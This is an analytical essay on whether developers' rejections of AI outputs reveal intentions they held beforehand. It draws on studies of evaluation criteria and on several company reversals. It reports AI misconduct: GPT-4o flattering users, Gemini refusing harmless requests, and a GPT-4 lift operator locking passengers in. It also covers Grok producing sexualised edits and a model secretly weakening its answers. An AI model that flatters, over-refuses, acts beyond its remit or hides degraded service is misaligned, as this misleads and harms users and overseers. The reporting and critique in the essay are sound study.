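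People wrote roughly as many criteria after seeing the answers as before, but the experts wrote different kinds. They based their first criteria on professional knowledge. One dietitian, for instance, set limits for added sugar and minimums for fibre and protein. After seeing the answers, the experts focused more on presentation. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading any answers, but averaged 4.2 each afterwards. Criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6.

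Some of the later criteria were corrections. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and "carb cycling", a dietitian added that answers should include neither. This criterion seems to have depended on the output, but the same dietitian also wrote that answers should not include "specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting". If she wrote that first, she already had a policy against fad diets and was applying it to two more.

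Other criteria only described features of the answers just read. After reading an answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice for the user, a dietitian wrote that an answer should say "right away" whether the product is ideal. Experts, lay users and models all converged on such features. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether this was real drift or something more like overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training examples and does badly on new ones. A developer who overfits has formed a criterion, but it may not apply to the next batch of outputs.

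This leads Szymanski and colleagues to advise experts to write their criteria before seeing any output, so that the outputs don't narrow their thinking, and to return later for a slow review if there is money for it. They haven't tested whether this produces better criteria. Shankar and colleagues instead want developers to grade outputs and revise their criteria at the same time.

Every participant saw outputs before the second round, so the study can't show what people would have added after another fifteen minutes with the request alone. The instructions also invited participants to add or refine criteria, which most people will take as a hint that they should. This matters for the detection reading, because some of the criteria that seem to come from the outputs may just be second thoughts that people would have had anyway.

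### How many people change their minds

Later papers tend to take the original finding as given. *RubricCraft* (2026), for example, calls EvalGen its closest precedent and repeats that some criteria exist only relative to the outputs people have seen. Other recent studies give some idea of how common such changes in criteria are and what prompts them.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people to judge whether a simulated farm worker was behaving respectfully. The worker moved around a small grid, picking apples and collecting rubbish, and each worker owned a quarter of the land. Participants explained their verdicts on a few examples to a chatbot, which guessed what they were paying attention to and suggested other things they might consider. They could then revise their verdicts if their idea of respect had changed, and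 seven of the 21 did. In a second study, nine people judged what a driverless car should do when someone was bound to be hurt, and only one revised their verdicts.

Many participants started from a simple idea, such as staying on one's own land, and made it more complicated when an example didn't fit. Others reported no change, including one person in the driving study who said that their "rules remained consistent". These figures suggest that drift is common but not universal, and that it may be rarer where people start with firmer views. They are only rough, because the software allowed one round of revision and some people may have changed their minds without going back. The chatbot's suggestions also prompted some of the changes, so examples alone might have produced fewer.

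Some apparent drift may be confusion. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessed chatbots' answers over several rounds using criteria the researchers gave them. They became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. They often mistook one criterion for another, and some judged a source's credibility by how many references an answer listed. A verdict that changes for such reasons is weak evidence about whether the person had an earlier intent.

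How much a criterion's meaning drifts probably also depends on its wording. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova et al., 2026) studies "soft" descriptions, such as "is interesting" or "original", which allow many reasonable interpretations. People in the study largely agreed about which descriptions were softer, and they did interpret the softer ones in more varied ways. Holter and colleagues argue that clarifying a soft description isn't simply recovering a meaning already in the user's mind, since users may discover which distinctions matter only when they see the description applied. We would expect much less drift in what the team meant by "Refund only what we sold", which is fairly hard, than in what it meant by "Keep customers happy", which is very soft.

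### Agreement about written specifications

AI companies write long documents about how their models should behave. If these documents settled most cases in advance, competent readers should usually agree on whether an output complies. Two studies from 2025 tested this using language models as readers.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's Model Spec by generating more than 300,000 requests that set two worthwhile values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the whole specification and judged whether OpenAI's models had complied with it.

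Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% of 5,000 responses, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations, not oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. One model found no violation because the curriculum contained nothing false, while another counted leaving out such well-established theories as a failure of accuracy.

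Readers can also agree that an output complies even when the specification leaves a good deal open. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence from household items, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, and the judges found all the responses compliant. Like the team's attitude to B, the specification ruled out some behaviour without settling what the models should do instead.

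Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose contested requests. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and five smaller models judged whether each reply followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those 20, this happened in over 85%. One of the two requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and it is hard to say what that would require of a reply about formatting a spreadsheet, for example.

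Five judges can often fail to be unanimous even when any two of them usually agree. If each judge independently gives the more popular answer 87% of the time, all five will give that answer in only 0.87⁵ ≈ 50% of conversations, although any two will agree in 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 77%. A rule on which the judges lack consensus in half of the conversations could therefore have about the same pairwise agreement as Zhang and colleagues found for their most similar judges.

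The table compares these results with those of Blair and colleagues, who used human judges. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no more than chance would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Study | Judges | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and colleagues, farm | 21 people | Whether an agent was respectful | Kappa 0.34 |
| Blair and colleagues, driving | 9 people | Moral dilemmas | Kappa 0.46 |
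| Zhang and colleagues | 3 models | Conflicts between values | Kappa 0.42; pairs agreed on 68%, 72% and 77% |
| He and colleagues | 5 models | Ordinary conversations | Under half unanimous for 20 of 56 rules |

Disagreement is common on contested outputs. The results of He and colleagues suggest that it also occurs on unremarkable ones if the rule is vague enough. None of these studies measured agreement on outrageous outputs, which are the usual examples in the argument from on-sight rejection.

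He and colleagues describe one such output. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. GPT-4 learned from a passenger that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, it locked them in. Most people would reject this at once, but they would have to think harder to say which of the Laws it broke. Their quick verdict would be based on their own values, and would be little evidence of what the Laws already required.

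Agreement among readers can come from a shared way of reading as well as from the text itself. He and colleagues took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and, without changing their wording, told the judges how to interpret them, for example narrowly or in light of their purpose. Disagreement was usually at or near its highest when the judges had no such guidance. The judges in both studies were models, so their verdicts are evidence of how clear the documents are, and only indirectly of what their writers intended.

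### Asking for the verdict first

Researchers who study drift usually learn what people think by showing them outputs, and then have to guess what those people thought beforehand. Few ask people to predict their own verdicts. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) come fairly close in *DimSteer*. Their editing tool finds ways a model's drafts tend to vary, such as formality, and offers a slider for each. Before seeing the sliders, sixteen people read a draft and wrote down what they meant to change.

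Afterwards, all 16 participants agreed that the sliders covered things they had wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for them. One had wanted a work message to have "more seriousness" and recognised "Formality" as "what I meant", which sounds like an intent they already had but had not fully expressed. Another wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable and liked a slider called "Dissonance", but said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it." That participant may have been forming part of the intent while using the slider. However, both participants were accepting a suggestion, whereas the shop's team was rejecting an output. People's reports of what they had wanted all along are also subject to the memory errors that Goethals and Reckman found.

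A better experiment would give some people an earlier intent and others none, so the researchers would know who had one. Suppose 225 pairs of people each plan a customer-service assistant for an online shop and write its instructions. At random, 75 of the pairs must also decide how it should respond when customers mention risky investments. Another 75 read the same material about customers' finances but decide about delivery times instead. The remaining 75 decide about delivery times and read nothing about money. The second group tests whether thinking about savings might make people quicker to object, even if they hadn't decided anything about risky investments.

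The next day, one member of each pair reads 24 outputs, ranging from outrageous to borderline, and predicts which ones the other member will reject and what that person will want instead. A stranger who has read only the pair's instructions makes the same predictions. The other member then sees the outputs for the first time, in random order, and has three seconds to accept or reject each one before writing a replacement. Having someone else make the predictions avoids the electro-fink problem.

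The first comparison is how often each group immediately rejects an output like B. The earlier calculation assumed 95% for people with a standing intent and 80% for people without one. With 75 verdicts in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If the groups reject B equally often, an immediate rejection of B is no evidence of an earlier intent. Some pairs in the first group will probably decide that the assistant may encourage customers' investments. If they then recoil from B, they will be rejecting something their own plan allowed.

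The predictions would help with the subtler outputs. If partners do no better than strangers, the verdicts probably come from values nearly everyone shares, or from judgments nobody could have foreseen. If partners do better, especially at predicting the replacements, the pair had settled something the written instructions didn't convey. An extra group could fill the gap in Szymanski and colleagues' design by spending the same time rereading its instructions without seeing any outputs, then listing whatever it would add. Criteria this group lists just as often don't depend on seeing the outputs.

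The experiment might underestimate how much real teams have already settled, because two strangers who made a decision in a laboratory the day before have less developed intentions than a team that has planned for months. A company could run a rougher version with its own staff. A colleague who won't be grading would predict the team's verdicts on a sample of the first week's logs and keep the predictions sealed until the team has finished.

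## Records of AI systems whose developers reversed them

Nobody has run that experiment, but several AI companies have publicly reversed something they had just released, and some had written down beforehand what they wanted. Their records are messier than experimental data because the same company usually built the system, judged it and described what happened. We can compare these cases by what the company had written beforehand, who objected and when, whether people inside the company agreed, and whether the new position lasted.

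### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users absurdly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on Monday 28 April and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

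In the first, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explains that it wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective but paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin" and was much happier with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, as he explains in a post of the same title (Willison, 2025).

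OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update's training and the decision to launch it. OpenAI trains the model to write answers that score well on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

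Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, let a small number of users try the model, and asked experienced staff to talk to it in what the company calls "vibe checks". The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back based only on that impression. It chose to launch the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

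OpenAI had already written that it didn't want flattery. Its Model Spec of 11 April, issued two weeks before the launch, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" (OpenAI, 2025). When users ask for a critique, the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user shares a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and OpenAI counts it as a violation to praise the poem without mentioning the error.

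This written record is dated and specific, and it clearly covers the cereal café. The shop's team had no such record for output B. Under another guideline, which comes close to covering B, the assistant should briefly point out when a conversation may conflict with a user's long-term goals and then respect the user's decision.

The same document doesn't settle how warm the model should be. Its section "Be empathetic" has the same level of authority as the section on sycophancy, so the levels don't determine which takes priority. In one example, a user is thrilled to be going to law school, and OpenAI counts it as a violation to reply that law school is a lot of work and ask whether the user feels ready. If the user were equally thrilled about investing in a friend's restaurant, the two sections would favor different replies. Before the launch, OpenAI also wrote that its guidelines on being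 approachable were still "under active development as we learn what works best for our users".

Users rejected the update quickly and without qualification, but the first reaction of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was mixed. He announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality" but admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for gushing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). On 25 April he also agreed with a user who found the model "very yes-man like", according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). Two days later he called the recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying".

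Some staff had objected even earlier. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal testing, but anyone who read only OpenAI's post would think nobody had named the problem.

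Hill and Valentino-DeVries agree with OpenAI that some insiders disliked the update before the public saw it, so bad publicity can't be the only source of the verdict against it. But the testers had already seen the outputs, so their unease could reflect either an earlier intention or a judgment they formed on seeing them. OpenAI describes the testers as people who have "internalized the Model Spec" and who also use "judgment and taste".

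The launch is evidence that OpenAI hadn't decided how much it would give up to avoid flattery. In Bratman's terms, the aim of avoiding flattery didn't constrain the launch. OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI also says in the Model Spec that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, so falling short of it was not in itself a reason to hold a model back.

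A defender of prior intent could reply that OpenAI was firmly against flattery and failed to notice how much of it the model produced. That plausibly explains the launch, since managers were weighing good scores against a vague warning. It explains less well why OpenAI then went back to the version from late March, one of the updates Altman had just called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. By then it knew about the problem, and it still accepted some flattery in return for better performance elsewhere.

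Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT more flattering on purpose and withdrawn the change only because of the reaction. Lambert disagrees and blames errors in training and evaluation. He adds that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies aren't thinking about how to retain users. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team, and that the flattering version did well on it. Lambert may be right about the trainers even if others at OpenAI had different priorities. It would then be unclear whose intent counts as the company's.

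The objection to gross flattery has lasted, but OpenAI has kept changing how warm ChatGPT is. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating, and users complained that it was cold. OpenAI soon made it friendlier, and said that it had "felt too formal" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy (the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* quotes the post in full). It also brought GPT-4o back for paying users who missed its warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further changes to ChatGPT's style in January, February, March and May 2026.

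### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google paused its chatbot Gemini's ability to create pictures of people, about three weeks after introducing it. Critics, including Elon Musk, had complained that the feature misrepresented the race of historical figures (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan 2024). He wrote of the results: "This wasn't what we intended." Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for pictures of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended"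 and refused some harmless requests.

Google is unlikely ever to have wanted false pictures of history, since these, like Hart's extreme violations, would defeat almost any purpose the feature could have had. But Raghavan's phrase "failed to account for" could mean that Google had a policy on historical pictures and forgot to build it in, or that nobody had thought about them. He cites no earlier document that would show which, and doesn't mention whether anyone at Google had objected before the launch. Lambert thinks the public would have been far more forgiving if Google had already stated in a published specification that it wanted factual accuracy, especially about history.

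Raghavan's explanation also doesn't settle how Gemini should handle many requests. Under it, Gemini should show a range of people when asked for football players, and exactly what was asked for when the request is for "a Black teacher in a classroom". One unsettled example is a request for a crowd at a market in Victorian London. Most Londoners then were white, but not all, so a mixed crowd could be accurate or misleading depending on the mixture. Google may have had no view about that before or after the pause. It began letting Gemini generate pictures of people again about six months after the pause, starting with paying users.

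### Corrections that followed public pressure

Google and OpenAI could both point to a good aim that had gone wrong, but this is harder for xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In January 2026, people were using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Researchers estimated the rate at thousands an hour. Nolan (2026) reported that on 9 January, after widespread condemnation, xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers.

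Five days later, the safety team at X, Musk's social media platform, announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for both paying and non-paying users. It would also stop generating such pictures where they are illegal. DW describes the announcement as a response to a global backlash, and Pakistan Today's *xAI puts limits on Grok image editing after concerns from California, Europe* (2026) mentions pressure from regulators. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that people could still make the edits.

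xAI did have something in writing. Its acceptable-use policy already forbade people to depict anyone's likeness pornographically. But that was a rule for users, and a company can forbid a use without having decided that its system should refuse to help. Insiders seem to have been divided about such refusals. A source told CNN that Musk had resisted guardrails for Grok, according to a report carried by KEYT. A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* claimed that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model. One engineer, Devin Kim, is suing xAI and alleges that it fired him in September 2025 after he had repeatedly complained about Grok's safety (Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). These are claims by anonymous sources and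 a litigant, but they fit together.

They also fit the order of events. If xAI had already intended Grok to refuse such edits, we would expect it to block them first rather than keep offering them to subscribers. The paywall might have been a stopgap, since it immediately reduces the number of users and makes the remaining ones easier to identify. But the second step was also partial, because X limited the ban on generating new pictures to places where the law required it. If the company had been acting on its own earlier view of what is decent, it would have had little reason to limit the ban this way. The correction is therefore weak evidence of what xAI had meant, though it is good evidence of what the public and regulators wouldn't tolerate.

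Anthropic's reversal in June 2026 is unusual because the company had written down the policy it later withdrew. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model and its safeguards, Anthropic said it would weaken the model's answers to requests aimed at "frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models) and that this "will not be visible to the user". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found the restriction on page 13 of the system card, and Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* also quotes it, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the documentation didn't disclose it.

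AI researchers were furious, and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy at the White House, called the policy "shockingly hostile". By the next evening Anthropic had given in and agreed to tell users when it passed such a request to a weaker model. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said in a statement. It isn't publicly known whether any of its staff had objected beforehand. The change has lasted at least in part. Alberto confirms in *Fable is Back* that users still got notices of blocked requests when Anthropic relaunched the model on 1 July, after withdrawing it for other reasons.

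The detection reading fails for the secrecy, because Anthropic had considered whether users should know and decided that they shouldn't. The word "tradeoff" suggests that it had weighed openness against something else and then changed the weights, though someone could argue that it had temporarily lost sight of a deeper commitment to being honest with users. Anthropic still intended the restriction itself, which it defended on grounds of national security, according to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*. This was the fastest of the four reversals, at about a day, even though Anthropic had originally intended the opposite.

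### Two rejections on a scale

Suppose a team can choose how many borderline requests its assistant answers, from 0 (none) to 100 (all). At 95, the assistant explains to an angry teenager how to get into a neighbour's phone. Everyone on the team is immediately and sincerely appalled, and an engineer turns the setting down to 20. Now the assistant won't tell a nurse the maximum dose of a common painkiller, and the whole team is just as quickly and sincerely appalled.

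If 95 is too permissive, so is everything above it, and if 20 is too strict, so is everything below it. That leaves 74 of the 101 possible settings, the whole numbers from 21 to 94, and the team hasn't said which of them it wants.

Two teams with quite different aims could give the same pair of verdicts. Suppose one team would most like its assistant to answer 35 of every 100 borderline requests, the other would prefer 80, and each accepts anything within ten of its preferred number. Both reject 95 and 20. The assistant answers 45 more requests at 80 than at 35. If 42 of those extra answers are useful and 3 do harm, choosing between the two settings means deciding whether one harmful answer matters more than 14 useful ones. Only the first team thinks it does, but nobody could tell from their rejections which team was which.

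A third team might have no favourite and accept anything from 40 to 70. If the engineer starts at 95 and comes down five points at a time, the team will first be satisfied at 70. If the engineer starts at 20 and goes up, the team will first be satisfied at 40. Either way, its members may say, "Yes, that's what we meant," although the 30-point difference comes entirely from where the engineer started.

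OpenAI found GPT-4o too flattering and then, within four months, found GPT-5 too formal, which is roughly the opposite fault. Its later adjustments don't prove that it had no target, because the models and how people used them were also changing. But OpenAI has moved away from the idea of one right setting. Altman wrote during the GPT-4o episode in April that the company would eventually have to offer "multiple options", and OpenAI's first account of the episode said that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users.

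Anthropic also greatly loosened Fable 5's biology filters. They were at first so strict that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, as Understanding AI found. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone do harm (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If the filters had been blocking 60 of every 100 borderline biology requests, a cut of that size would have raised the number answered from 40 to 91. Anthropic could have made this change while believing throughout that blocking basic biology is absurd and helping to make a weapon is unacceptable.

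Sometimes a company does have an exact setting in mind. In January 2026 OpenAI deliberately reduced how long GPT-5.2 thinks in its standard mode. According to its release notes, it also reduced the time for the extended mode by accident, and restored the previous value on 4 February. Because OpenAI had a particular setting to return to, it makes sense to say that it had already intended something else. Yet the correction took more than three weeks, whereas the team with the scale rejected two settings instantly without having any precise intent.

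Some patterns of verdicts would count against a settled intent. Suppose a team reads a hundred answers produced at a setting of 60 and approves the setting, then reads a similar hundred a week later and rejects it as too permissive. Reading the answers the first time matters because people can approve a number on a dashboard without knowing what it will do. If one of the answers injured somebody during the week, the team has learned something new and may be applying the same intent to it. If nothing like that happened, either the team's intent changed or it never had a settled one about 60. If the team went back to approving the setting a week later, wavering would be a better explanation than a change of intent.

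A team's judgments can also be inconsistent when made close together. If the team rejects 50 as too permissive and accepts the more permissive 70 on the same afternoon, no setting or range can be what it wanted. The same is true if it finds 60 too strict just after seeing 90 but too permissive just after seeing 30.

OpenAI approved the flattering update and then withdrew it, which looks a little like the team's change of mind about 60. But the people who approved the launch relied heavily on scores and learned a lot from watching the public use the model, so the reversal is only weak evidence that they had no settled intent.

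### Accounts written afterwards

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies, which wrote their accounts afterwards with customers and regulators in mind. Hindsight bias may affect even honest accounts, and a company facing criticism has other reasons to present an outcome as an accident.

OpenAI wrote that its update had urged impulsive actions and fuelled anger "in ways that were not intended", and Google said much the same of Gemini's pictures. A company could write this whether or not it had ever thought about the outcome, so the word "intended" is weak evidence that the developers had already intended something else.

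Meta's statement in July 2026 was even vaguer. Its new image model, Muse Image, let people generate pictures based on other people's public Instagram photos, and Meta had opted those people in automatically. Meta removed the feature several days later. The National's *Why the Meta chief AI officer's 'moral imperative' push is so hollow* (2026) quotes Meta as saying, "Our intent was to provide a useful creative tool and to give people control." People could opt out, but they would have had more control if Meta had asked them first. The stated intent is broad enough to fit both designs, so it can't show that Meta had meant to ask first. Meta and Google both wrote that their features had "missed the mark", but neither gave evidence of what it had been aiming for.

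A company can also make its intent look clear by blaming one person and treating that person's intent as separate from its own. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025, after Grok had blocked results accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee. This may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check who else had known or agreed.

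OpenAI's first account doesn't mention that any testers had doubts. From that account alone, the episode would look like a simple case of developers discovering a fault and rejecting it. The second account shows that the developers had a warning and chose to go ahead.

Admissions such as "the wrong call" and "the wrong tradeoff" deserve more trust, because they are embarrassing and a company could easily have left them out. They also benefit the company, though, since candour earns goodwill, as Willison's delighted response to OpenAI's second account shows. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources independently confirm that OpenAI launched despite the testers' doubts. But some of those sources spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously, and they were recalling events from months earlier, so they could easily have remembered a vague unease as a clear warning.

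Documents and tests that predate the outcome avoid most of these problems. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase it had decided to tolerate. But someone had chosen what the monitor should flag before that version produced any flagged content, so the reversal rested at least partly on a standard set beforehand.
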